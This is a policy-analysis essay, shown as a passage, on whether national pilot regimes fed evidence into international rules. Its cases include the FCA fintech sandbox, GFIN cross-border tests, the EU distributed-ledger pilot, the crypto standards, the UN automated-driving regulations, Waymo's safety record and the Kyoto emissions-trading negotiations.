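Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its plan for a sandbox in November 2015 and took the first applications in June 2016, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*. A firm goes through four steps: application, selection, testing and exit.

The FCA currently has five entry criteria. The product must be within the scope of its rules, be a genuine innovation, be likely to benefit consumers and be ready for testing, and the firm must need the regulator's support. Possible harm to consumers, markets or the financial system counts against an application. In the first year, 146 firms applied and 41 went on to test, according to DevelopmentAid's *UK ‘regulatory sandbox’ helps fast-track safe fintech innovation*.

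Each accepted firm gets a case officer, who helps design the test and guides the firm through the paperwork for a restricted authorisation. This allows the firm to try its product on only a limited number of customers. The firm also agrees on safeguards for those customers and reports regularly to the FCA. After about six months, it submits a final report on the outcome and leaves the sandbox. Many firms then apply for a permanent authorisation.

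The firm writes the final report for the FCA, so regulators in other countries learn what it contains only if the FCA tells them.

Other countries copied the sandbox quickly. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) reports 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021. In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), the law professor Hilary Allen cites an OECD estimate of about 100 sandboxes across all fields by 2023.

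Most of these governments cannot have relied on evidence that the British sandbox worked. The FCA reviewed its own scheme in 2017, but economists did not publish the first systematic study of its effects until 2020, when around 50 countries already had a sandbox. The sandbox therefore spread through the text route.

### What the evaluations measured

The most quoted finding about sandboxes, that firms raise about 15% more capital after entering one, comes from Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020). *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* used funding data on British fintech companies from 2014 to mid-2019, by which time the FCA had accepted 118 firms in five groups, about six months apart. This let the researchers compare firms that had already entered with firms that would enter later. The 15% difference, roughly $700,000, was measured over the two years after entry. A comparison with similar firms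 that never entered gave almost the same figure. Entry also raised a firm's chance of getting any funding by 50%.

The effect was strongest in the first two quarters after entry and was no longer statistically significant after four. Since a test lasts about two quarters, investors must have provided much of the money before they could see a final result. This fits the researchers' conclusion that acceptance by the FCA worked as a certificate of quality.

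Hellmann and colleagues studied the same sandbox and disagreed about the benefit to firms. They matched each participant with a start-up of the same age in the same industry, which left 46 pairs with usable accounts and 38 with usable funding data. The participants did better than their matches, but they did no better after the sandbox than before it. This suggests that the sandbox attracted or selected stronger companies rather than making them stronger. But with only 38 pairs, the study could easily have missed a gain of 15%.

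The researchers did find an effect on other companies. After a start-up entered the sandbox, more new companies appeared in the same industry and raised more money. They see this as support for sandboxes because it suggests that regulators' work with one firm makes entry easier for others.

Neither study measured whether customers were safer. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too early to assess effects on consumers or financial stability. The later version of their study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), added that participants were more likely to survive and obtained more patents, but these are also outcomes for the firms. People drafting an international standard would need figures on customers, such as how many lost money and how quickly failing firms returned what they owed them.

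The FCA's 2017 review reported that the FCA had worked with firms to design consumer protection safeguards for each test, but this does not show how well the safeguards worked.

### What regulators learned

Allen reviewed ten years of fintech sandboxes in the *Georgetown Journal of International Law*, partly to warn against copying them for AI. She doubts that regulators learned much from them.

Sandboxes contain an unrepresentative set of firms. Companies apply if they want the regulator's help. A company whose product already complies with the law has no need to apply, and one that claims the law doesn't cover it will not want to. The regulator then chooses among the applicants, often without clear criteria.

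Allen's next reason is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to put the industry's interests before the public's. A regulator that has chosen a firm and spent months helping it has a stake in the firm's success. It also gets much of its information from that firm and may lack the technical staff to question it.

The same loyalty may also stop regulators from sharing what they learn. If two countries are each testing a payment app, neither has much reason to tell the other about faults in its own app. The problem is the same as the promoter's in the earlier calculation, except that the regulator may keep quiet instead of sending a favourable report.

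Allen's most concrete evidence comes from Canada, where provincial regulators put crypto trading platforms in a sandbox. She draws on research by the law professor Douglas Sarro, who found that the platforms still could not comply with securities law when their exemptions were due to expire, so the regulators extended the exemptions instead of shutting the platforms down. Sarro also found that regulators tended to act on a risk only when it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities markets, or after it had caused serious and public harm. If he is right, the Canadian sandbox did not give regulators early warning of new risks, which is the main benefit they would hope to get from one.

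Defenders of sandboxes reply that ordinary rulemaking is slow and its rules are hard to change. The law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe, whom Allen quotes, argues that a sandbox can be adjusted quickly, exposes risks in a controlled setting and lets regulators and companies learn together. Mercatus Center's *The Sandbox Paradox* accepts that sandboxes may lead to favouritism but argues that this is manageable. It suggests admitting as many qualified firms as possible and letting third parties, such as industry groups, handle entry for their members.

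Much of the disagreement is about whether a live test gives a regulator information that a meeting would not. A 2019 report for the United Nations, which Allen cites, found that regulators could resolve most of the questions that came up in sandbox tests without live testing. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would take. These findings support her view that an advice office would often do as well for less money. But a live test can show how customers behave, such as how many misunderstand a risk warning, which the company itself may not know.

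Allen's evidence is weaker on whether regulators learned anything at all, since officials may have learned things they never published. But an unpublished lesson can help an international committee only if the official who learned it is on the committee or talks to someone who is.

### Testing in several countries at once

Regulators also tried to run sandbox tests together. The FCA proposed a "global sandbox" in 2018 and, with other regulators, launched the Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN) in January 2019, which now has over 70 members, according to the FCA's *Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN)*. In principle, a joint test would give several countries the same results, based on measures they had agreed on beforehand.

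| | Pilot, 2019 | Second round, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators taking part | 17 | 23 |
| Applications | 44 | 38 |
| Firms that went on to plan a test | 8 | 9 |
| Firms that tested | 0 | 2 |

GFIN's *Cross-Border Testing* (2020) explains why nobody tested in the pilot. None of the eight firms produced a plan that satisfied every regulator involved. Some products were still in development, and some firms had not found a partner abroad. The lack of a partner was a particular problem for companies that sell compliance software, because they needed a regulated financial firm to test it with. The regulators had also never defined "cross-border testing". Some applicants wanted to run one service between two countries, and others wanted only an introduction to a foreign regulator. Some firms filed as many as 14 applications.

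For the second round, GFIN agreed on a definition, replaced the separate applications with a single form and gave each firm a lead regulator. Results improved only slightly. According to GFIN's *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022), the main difficulty was that a firm still had to meet the entry criteria of every country where it wanted to test, and those criteria differed widely. For example, only some regulators accepted unauthorised firms. The remaining firms withdrew or could not get the regulators to agree to their plans.

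The two tests that took place had little to do with consumer products. Bedrock AI, a Canadian company, tested software that searches company disclosures for signs of fraud or crisis. The regulators that ran this test were from Ontario, Alberta, Quebec and British Columbia, so it did not cross a national border. BR-AG, a Polish company, tested a sustainability reporting template with regulators from Lithuania, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Bermuda.

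Regulators liked both products, but the tests were not rigorous. GFIN acknowledges that the participants should have agreed on more detailed criteria for success before they began. Later discussion of those criteria led Bedrock AI to change its product during the project. The regulators also lacked data analysts and other specialists.

GFIN had told firms from the start that it was not trying to harmonise the rules. That was a sensible way to get 23 regulators to join, but it also meant none of them had to consider what a common rule should say. By 2025, according to Allen, there had been no further round.

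### The EU's regime for securities on distributed ledgers

The European Union's pilot regime for distributed ledgers has clearer reporting lines than most sandboxes. National regulators attach conditions to each operator's permission. CSD Prague, a Czech operator, agreed to report periodically to the Czech central bank on how it handles trades that fail to settle. The German operator 21X reports its trading to the national regulator and meets with it every month. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, collects data from the operators and reports to the European Commission, which then has three months to report to the EU's parliament and governments.

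ESMA's 2025 review of the regime also lists the rules each operator is exempt from, why the operator asked for the exemptions and what it promised in return. Sandboxes usually keep this information private. A regulator in another country could use the list to see which parts of its own law would obstruct similar operators.

The regime had produced very little activity to report. It took effect in March 2023, and the first operator received permission in October 2024. By the end of May 2025, CSD Prague had registered six share issues worth about €11.9 million and one debt issue worth €401. 21X had opened only ten days earlier and had recorded one debt issue of up to $500 million. The third operator, 360X, had not started. It had asked for no exemptions, and its trading platform does not itself use a distributed ledger.

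ESMA found no significant price swings or market abuse, but there were too few trades for this to mean much. It learned more about the obstacles firms faced. Neither working platform could settle payments in central bank money, the safest kind, or had a live connection to the ordinary settlement systems. Firms also complained about the size limits. The regime admits only shares in companies worth less than €500 million and bond issues below €1 billion, and it caps the total at €6 billion.

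ESMA nevertheless advised the EU to make the regime permanent, raise the limits and drop the six-year maximum for permissions. It acknowledged that it had not formally assessed the impact of these changes and that there was a "lack of evidence" on the regime's risks and effectiveness. It reasoned that companies hesitate to invest in a platform that the law may close after six years, so the time limit was holding back the experiment. This is plausible, but it reverses the usual order of a pilot, because the EU would make the regime permanent to get the evidence that was supposed to help it decide whether to do so.

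The Commission followed up in December 2025 by including changes to the regime in a larger capital markets package. The EU's governments agreed their position on it on 9 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Savings and investments union* (2026), and the parliament must also agree before it becomes law. From June 2027, the European Central Bank will accept securities issued on regulated ledger platforms as collateral for its loans to banks, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *ECB to accept DLT-issued securities as collateral from June 2027*. That may bring in larger institutions, whose absence ESMA had noted.

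### What the crypto standards drew on

Three international bodies have written the main standards on crypto-assets. The Basel Committee sets capital rules for banks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries set up in 2009, looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) brings together regulators of stock and other securities markets.

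The FSB's recommendations show most clearly what influenced the drafters. In May 2022 TerraUSD, a crypto-asset designed to keep a value of one dollar, lost almost all of its value within days. The FSB published draft recommendations in October. In November FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, went bankrupt after using billions of dollars of its customers' money. The FSB's final text, issued in July 2023, strengthened the recommendations on protecting customers' assets, conflicts of interest and cooperation between countries. The FSB cited both the events of the past year and comments on the draft as reasons for the changes.

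These failures would pass the four tests. They happened before the FSB settled its text, and the FSB discussed them, changed provisions between the draft and the final version, and gave a reason for the changes. Newspapers reported the failures widely, so nobody had to submit the results.

IOSCO published 18 recommendations in November 2023, a year after FTX failed. They address many of the faults seen at FTX, such as a company running an exchange while also trading on it and holding its customers' assets. IOSCO based the remedies mainly on its existing principles for securities markets, reasoning that similar activities should face similar rules. It could therefore write most of the text without results from any trial.

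The British sandbox may have influenced IOSCO through the expertise of FCA officials, since the FCA led the group that prepared the recommendations. By then the FCA had run its sandbox for seven years and had seen many firms' plans. But it had supervised ordinary markets for much longer, and there is no evidence of which experience its officials drew on.

The Basel Committee's standard depends even less on trials. The Committee proposed its strictest rule in June 2021, before the collapses, and kept it in the final standard of December 2022. Under that rule, a bank that holds €100 of an asset such as bitcoin must generally count it as €1,250 when it calculates how much capital it needs. The bank needs capital of at least 8% of that amount, or €100. It could then lose the whole holding without using its depositors' money, so the Committee could write the rule without knowing how likely that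 loss was.

The standard contains some numerical thresholds. A bank may offset some of its crypto positions against one another only if the asset meets several conditions, including an average market value of at least $10 billion over the previous year, which anyone can check from public market data. Sandboxes, where firms serve a limited number of customers for six months, don't produce comparable data.

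National laws may also have influenced the FSB's text. The FSB surveyed national approaches while preparing its recommendations, and the EU had adopted a general law on crypto-assets by June 2023, shortly before the FSB finished. But the EU law was not based on a pilot.

| Experience | Came first? | Results submitted? | Used by the drafters? | Provision changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British sandbox, from 2016 | Yes | Not shown | Not shown, though the FCA led IOSCO's group | Not shown |
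| GFIN's two tests, 2021 | Yes, before the final texts | Not shown | Not shown, and neither product was a crypto-asset | Not shown |
| EU ledger regime | No, the first operator was authorised in October 2024 | Too late for the texts of 2022 and 2023 | No | No |
| Market failures of 2022 | Yes, before the FSB's final text | Already public | Yes, by the FSB | Yes, in the FSB's final text |

Sandboxes were poorly suited to producing the evidence these bodies needed. The worst losses of 2022 came from fraud and mass customer withdrawals. A test with few customers is unlikely to set off a mass withdrawal, and the entry criteria are meant to keep dangerous products out. FTX ran its main exchange from the Bahamas. Like the companies Allen describes, which claim the law does not apply to them, it had little reason to ask a strict regulator for supervision.

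Sandboxes could have helped with narrower questions. IOSCO recommends that regulators make sure crypto companies assess whether a product suits a customer. Dozens of sandboxes could have measured how often customers misunderstood what they were buying under different kinds of warning. That would have required a common method of measurement, which the regulators in GFIN did not try to agree on.

The EU's ledger regime may yet provide useful evidence for the Basel Committee. When the Committee revised its standard in July 2024, it kept the stricter treatment for assets on "permissionless" ledgers, which anyone can help to run, because it judged that some of their risks could not yet be controlled well enough. 21X, which opened ten months after the revision, operates on such a ledger, Polygon, but allows only approved users to trade. In November 2025 the Committee agreed to speed up a review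 of parts of the standard, and ESMA has offered to write a follow-up report if the EU extends its regime. A record of how often trades on 21X failed, and why, would be directly relevant to the Committee's judgement, provided the platform has enough trades by then.

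## Did road trials of self-driving cars shape the UN vehicle rules?

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules for self-driving cars. These cars had by then driven hundreds of millions of miles, so the drafters had far more trial data available than those who wrote the ship or drone rules, but there is little sign that the data changed the text. The clearest use of national measurements was in a 2020 rule for motorways, which drew on measurements of human drivers.

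### The two agreements

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, writes rules on how manufacturers must build vehicles. It works under two agreements, and a country can join either or both. The table combines the accounts in Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) and a European Commission proposal (2025).

| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
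|---|---|---|
| Members include | The EU, Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia | The United States, China and Canada, as well as the EU, Japan and Britain |
| Voting | Qualified majority of those voting | Consensus of those voting |
| Effect | Binds the countries that apply a regulation, and they accept one another's approvals | Offers a template, which each country may or may not put into its own law |

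The United States is not a party to the 1958 Agreement because it checks cars differently. Most members of that agreement use type approval, in which a government authority tests and approves a model before the manufacturer may sell it. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and that federal law requires the safety standards to be specific and objective. The country where Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, operates can therefore help write the worldwide rules without having to apply them.

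### Automated lane keeping

A separate treaty, the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, governs whether a car may drive itself at all. It binds most European countries and requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Germany and four other European countries proposed an amendment, in force since 2016, that accepts systems the driver can override or switch off. A second amendment, in force since July 2022, treats the driver requirement as met while an automated system is driving, provided the system complies with the technical rules and traffic law of the country it is in. Governments did not need trial results for either change because they were deciding only whether automated driving could be lawful.

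The World Forum adopted UN Regulation 157 in June 2020, under the 1958 Agreement. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates within its lane. The driver may look away but must be ready to take over. At first, the regulation allowed this only at speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour and on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists.

The car must not cause collisions that it could reasonably foresee and prevent. To help authorities judge which collisions are preventable, guidance in an annex sets figures for a competent and careful human driver. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g within 0.6 seconds. At 60 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 19 metres before the brakes come on. According to the guidance, the first figure comes from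 Japanese research, the second from data in common use in Japan, and the braking figures from experiments by Japan and the American road safety regulator, NHTSA.

Here national evidence shaped an international agreement in the plainest way, because national measurements appear as numbers in the text. But the measurements came from research on ordinary drivers, which did not require a pilot regime. Japan's law permitting automated lane keeping took effect in April 2020, two months before the vote, and Japan approved the first car with such a system, a Honda, that November. Germany had changed its traffic law in 2017, but its first approval, for Mercedes, came in December 2021.

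In June 2022 the World Forum raised the speed limit for automated driving to 130 kilometres an hour and allowed automatic lane changes. At that speed the model driver would cover about 42 metres before braking. By then Honda had leased about 100 cars with its system and Mercedes had only just begun to sell its own, so the drafters must have relied mainly on models, test tracks and what they knew of motorway traffic.

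Germany's 2021 law goes further and allows driverless vehicles in approved areas under remote technical supervision. Owners must store specified driving data and give it to the national vehicle authority on request. This setup is better for learning than that of most pilot regimes, but there is no sign that the authority has sent results to the UN drafters.

### What the World Forum adopted in 2026

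The drafters of a wider rule covering every kind of road expected to finish quickly. *Certification of AVs* (Balcombe, 2020) gives early 2021 as the deadline for the underlying work. It took more than five years longer.

The World Forum adopted two texts with matching technical requirements, one under each agreement. Global Technical Regulation 26, under the 1998 Agreement, passed on 24 June 2026 with twelve votes in favour, including those of the United States, China, the EU and Russia. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session reports in *ADS* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules.

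Regulation 185, under the 1958 Agreement, will bind the countries that apply it, but it is not yet in force. A notice dated 30 July 2026 gave governments six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation will be considered adopted and will probably take effect at the end of January 2027. Early reports that the new rules would take effect within about a month were therefore wrong about this regulation.

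Both texts rest on a safety case, a structured argument by the manufacturer that its system is free from unreasonable risk. It consists of claims, arguments for them and supporting evidence. A manufacturer might claim, for example, that its car will not drive into a stretch of motorway closed for roadworks. It would argue that the car recognises cones, signs and parked works vehicles, and stops or changes lane if unsure. Its evidence might be several thousand simulated closures, a few dozen on a test track and records of real ones. The authority or an assessor examines the case and can ask for demonstrations or more tests. The manufacturer must also show that its simulations are credible and have its safety management audited.

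Once the cars are on sale, the manufacturer has to monitor them and report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). These reports give regulators evidence after approval. Each vehicle must also carry a device that records safety-relevant data.

The texts set almost no numerical requirements. The system has to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human, but draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers decide how to define that driver and favors no single approach. A company could use a model like the one in Regulation 157 or a quite different one. The rule with the most road data behind it is therefore less precise than Regulation 157, which was written in 2020, when there was hardly any. The reason is probably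 its scope. A table can describe the few kinds of danger involved in keeping a lane on a motorway, but driving through a city involves too many.

This design reduces what a national trial can contribute beforehand. Each manufacturer supplies evidence about its own cars, and the authority judges it case by case, but under the 1958 Agreement the other countries have to accept the result. According to the reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Switzerland asked in January 2026 whether the draft's competence requirements for approval authorities also applied to countries that merely receive an approval, and Britain replied that they applied only to the country that grants one. A small country may thus admit a car based on foreign evidence that it lacks the staff to check.

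A separate proposal to amend the lane-keeping rules would narrow this gap. Manufacturers would summarise their testing for each territory where the system can be active, and the approving authority would notify the other authorities at least 30 days in advance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, two industry associations oppose the compulsory notice but would support sharing the documents.

### What the drafters worked from

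The drafters built the 2026 texts largely out of earlier UN texts. In a July 2024 working table listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2024), they turned the forum's own guidelines on automated driving into draft requirements, with proposals and comments alongside. The December 2025 papers in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* are mostly about wording. Canada wrote about aligning the two texts, Germany about signals from other systems, and industry bodies about how to describe artificial intelligence.

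One late exchange gives a sense of how the experts settled questions. In May 2026 an organisation called Sentient Futures proposed counting animals among "other road users". Some experts saw a difficulty without needing data, asking whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the matter until its July meeting.

According to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026), China's industry ministry organised research institutes and companies to submit dozens of technical proposals, along with results from closed tracks, public roads and trials in which vehicles communicate with roadside equipment. *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives a similar account and adds that the proposals covered the driving task, how people and the system interact, and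 testing methods. If this is accurate, the Chinese trials pass the test of submission. But both accounts come from the government that ran the trials, and neither links a specific trial result to a provision of the regulation. The UN session reports on the regulation mention no trial data from any country.

The influence of people is easier to see. Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, Britain and the United States each supplied a co-chair of the drafting group, which met 35 times in the two years before the vote. Staff from carmakers' associations and standards bodies served as its secretaries, and the industry was more closely involved in the drafting than the people who share the road with its cars. Several of the governments had years of experience with test permits, and their officials must have brought that experience to the drafting.

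Some of the wording in the UN rules may have come from the EU. In August 2022, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU, at first only in small production runs. It already provided for safety management audits, checks on the credibility of simulations and reports from vehicles in service. But officials from EU countries were working in the UN groups at the same time, so the ideas could have moved in either direction. The direction is clearer in China, whose mandatory national standard builds on the global text and adds detail.

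The United States asked for data late. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA invited the public to send data supporting or challenging any requirement in the draft. It published the notice on 23 January 2026, the last day of the session at which the UN working party approved that draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the final changes to the binding text dealt mostly with numbering and brackets, apart from some on data recording and on what a car does when it can no longer drive safely. An American company that strongly objected to a safety requirement therefore had very little time to get it changed.

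### Waymo's safety record

Waymo calculated that, over 271 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). It put the reduction at 82% (Slashdot, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*). Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers.

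With that many events, chance matters little, and the true reduction would lie between about 79% and 85% if the human benchmark is right. The benchmark is harder to establish. It is 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the national rate of reported injuries that Kalra and Paddock used for 2013. Much of the gap is justified, because cities have more crashes per mile than the country as a whole and Waymo's researchers allow for unreported crashes. Still, the estimate of how many crashes went unreported can change the result more than another 50 million miles of driving would.

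An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, had a similar result. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The advantage varied from city to city, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) names Austin as the exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical and notes that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than those for human drivers.

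A UN drafter could have learned a good deal from this, but less than the headline suggests. The figures cover only Waymo, in a limited number of American cities. They measure injuries, and the distance driven is still just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock set as the minimum for comparing death rates. The human drivers in the comparison also include some who were drunk or looking at their phones, whereas the UN texts require the standard of a competent and careful driver. A car could therefore be much safer than the average driver without meeting the UN standard.

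There is no sign that anyone submitted the figures to the drafting group. The national evidence compares as follows:

| Experience | Came first? | Results submitted? | Used by the drafters? | Provision changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese measurements of human drivers | Yes, before Regulation 157, though not from a pilot regime | Yes | Yes | Yes, the guidance uses the numbers |
| Japanese and German lane-keeping cars | Barely, before the higher speed limit of 2022 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
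| China's road and track tests | Yes, before the 2026 texts | Yes, by China's own account | Not shown | Not shown |
| California's permits and Waymo's mileage | Yes, before the 2026 texts | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

### The California freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026, five months after the vote in Geneva, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from freeways under both the company's commercial permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV issues permits for testing and for commercial service, and publishes the collision reports that companies file.

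California's DMV banned Waymo from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the incidents at the construction site involved no collisions or injuries. The order covers only California, but the company then stopped freeway driving in its other markets too. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the faults.

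This is fairly good evidence that a pilot regime can correct an operator. The DMV responded to specific failures and left city-street service alone, which it could do because the permit sets conditions on where the cars may go. The correction was not quick, though. Waymo had halted freeway rides over safety for the second time in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and the DMV said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier measures.

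The Highway 101 case is much weaker evidence that trials correct rules. The DMV changed one company's permit but left its own general regulations as they were. The DMV is also a state agency, while NHTSA, a federal agency, represents the United States at the World Forum. Neither the crash reports that NHTSA collects nor Waymo's comparison of injury rates would have shown the problem on Highway 101, since nobody crashed.

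The UN drafters can use such experience when they amend the rules. In a second phase of work, they plan at least two rounds of amendments to both regulations, with final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs lists the drafting group's first session of that phase for 7 to 11 December 2026 in The Hague, with in-service reporting and road-safety research on the agenda. The World Forum has written its binding text first and will amend it as reports come in, whereas the IMO plans to collect data on ships before making its code binding.

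Roadworks would be a good subject for an early amendment, because a failure to recognise a closure is likely to recur wherever cones and signs are unfamiliar to the software. Reporting thresholds partly determine whether the drafters hear of such failures. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs contains templates for in-service reports and thresholds for a "critical occurrence". If authorities base these thresholds on collisions and near misses, a car that drives into an empty construction zone and harms nobody may never be reported.

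## What besides evidence carries a national regime into an agreement?

In the fields covered so far, trial results have seldom changed the text of an agreement. A country can prevail without them if it has leverage, such as a large market. Disputes over acid rain, carbon prices, engineered crops and mining in space help separate the effect of leverage from that of evidence. The acid rain case is the hardest to judge because the United States had both good results and a strong bargaining position.

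### Emissions trading at Kyoto

In 1990 the United States passed a law to cut sulphur dioxide, a gas from coal-fired power plants that causes acid rain. The law capped total emissions and gave each plant allowances to emit one ton each. A plant that emitted less could sell its spare allowances or save them. Suppose one plant can cut a ton for $100 and another for $500, and each has to cut ten tons. Without trading, they would spend $6,000 in total. If the first plant cuts twenty tons and sells ten allowances to the second, the same reduction costs $2,000.

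The scheme began in 1995 with 263 of the most polluting generating units, so American negotiators had almost three years of apparently excellent results when governments met in Kyoto in December 1997 to write a climate treaty. Environmental Defense Fund's *Acid Rain Cuts Hold Important, Affordable Lessons For Global Warming* (1997) reported that plants in the eastern United States had cut about a third more than the law required. Traded reductions cost $62 to $170 a ton, compared with forecasts of $350 to $1,000. The group had helped to design the scheme, but the government gave similar figures. In *Remarks at the National Geographic Society*, Clinton (1997) said the scheme was 40% ahead of schedule at less than half the most optimistic forecast cost, and proposed an international trading system for greenhouse gases.

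These figures did not show that trading was the reason for the low cost. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments* (Chan, Stavins and colleagues, 2012) explains that the deregulation of American railways in the 1980s had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana cheaper for plants in the east. About half of the first 263 units complied by switching or blending fuels. The government's 1990 forecast of $6.1 billion had also assumed trading, so the lower bill showed that the forecast was wrong but was little evidence of what trading had saved. Later research compared the scheme with conventional regulation and found savings of 15% to 90%. That supports the American argument, but most of it came after Kyoto.

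American officials also chose which results to mention. At a press conference in Kyoto, Stuart Eizenstat, who led the US delegation, pointed to the sulphur scheme and the removal of lead from petrol. "So, what we're doing is globalizing it," he said, according to The Planning Report's *Under Secretary of State Eizenstat on New Kyoto Climate Protocol* (1997). *Origins and Practice of Emissions Trading* (Gorman and Solomon, 2002) reports that participation in American schemes was high for lead and moderate for sulphur, but low for water pollution and low to moderate for the oldest air pollution scheme, which dates from 1974. Delegates who knew about all these schemes would have been less confident that a new one would work.

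Other governments' main doubts concerned things the sulphur results did not measure. The EU feared that countries would meet their targets by buying reductions that had already happened, notably in former communist countries, instead of making further cuts. China and many developing countries objected that trading would create a right to pollute. Eizenstat said the Chinese had remained very strong opponents, though the United States had sent half a dozen missions to China that year to discuss trading and similar schemes. Kenya came closest to asking for evidence. It wanted no trading until the climate convention's scientific advisers had considered the idea and someone had demonstrated its environmental benefits, but governments adopted the provision without waiting for either.

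On the last night of the Kyoto talks, the chairman circulated a compromise that left out emissions trading. He put it back after Eizenstat, the lead US negotiator, refused to accept the compromise, according to *Winners and Sinners on Global Warming* (Sandalow, 2005), a first-hand account by a member of the US team. The chairman told the Americans that they were the only delegation insisting on trading, but Eizenstat said that Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and Russia had agreed in concept to form a trading group with the United States.

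Sandalow gives two reasons why the United States insisted on trading. Studies had found many cheap reductions abroad, which the United States could pay for and count towards its own target. Trading might also persuade developing countries to accept targets, because they could then earn money from selling reductions. The domestic record made both hopes more credible, so it helps to explain why the United States wanted trading, but not why the others agreed. According to Skjærseth and Wettestad (2009), in *The Origin, Evolution and Consequences of the EU Emissions Trading System*, the United States would not accept a binding target without flexibility, and the EU gave way to get the target.

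### The European carbon price on flights

The EU later gained this leverage in aviation. It started its own emissions trading system in 2005, and in 2008 it passed a law to include flights from 2012. Any airline using a European airport, whether European or foreign, would have to hand in allowances for the emissions of the whole flight. At Kyoto, governments had left aviation emissions to ICAO, which had still not agreed on a global measure.

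The reaction was hostile. US airlines sued and lost in the EU's Court of Justice. China forbade its airlines to comply, and Congress gave the US transport secretary power to do the same for US airlines. In late 2012 the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from countries outside Europe, to give ICAO time to act. ICAO's members agreed in 2013 to develop a global scheme, and in 2016 they adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA).

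Little of CORSIA's design came from the European system. The EU caps emissions and lowers the cap over time, whereas CORSIA lets emissions grow and requires airlines to buy credits from projects elsewhere for emissions above a baseline. Participation was voluntary until the end of 2026. If the experience of charging flights within Europe had persuaded ICAO's members, they would probably have copied more of the European design. The European law seems to have influenced the timing of the agreement much more than its content.

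The EU can still put pressure on ICAO by threatening to charge more international flights. Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe* explains that EU law required the European Commission to judge by July 2026 whether ICAO had strengthened CORSIA enough, and to propose a wider European charge if not. CORSIA covers about 60% of emissions from international flights, below the 70% threshold in the EU's test, according to Euronews (2026). The Commission found CORSIA insufficient and proposed to charge flights leaving Europe from 2029, but only to destinations within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt. This limit exempts flights to the United States and China, which had both fought the first charge.

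States that the new charge would affect now use CORSIA to argue against it. ICAO (2026) objected on the day of the proposal that it would undermine the only global measure. *Middle Eastern states oppose EU aviation emissions plan* (Corry, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and Egypt asked at an ICAO conference in Montréal for CORSIA to remain the only scheme. Qatar also proposed that ICAO assess the impact of the EU's plans. That assessment might produce evidence on the cost to other countries, but not on whether the European scheme cuts emissions.

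In 2016 the negotiators were moved by the prospect of a European charge and by the chance to avoid it through something cheaper.

### The same lever on ships

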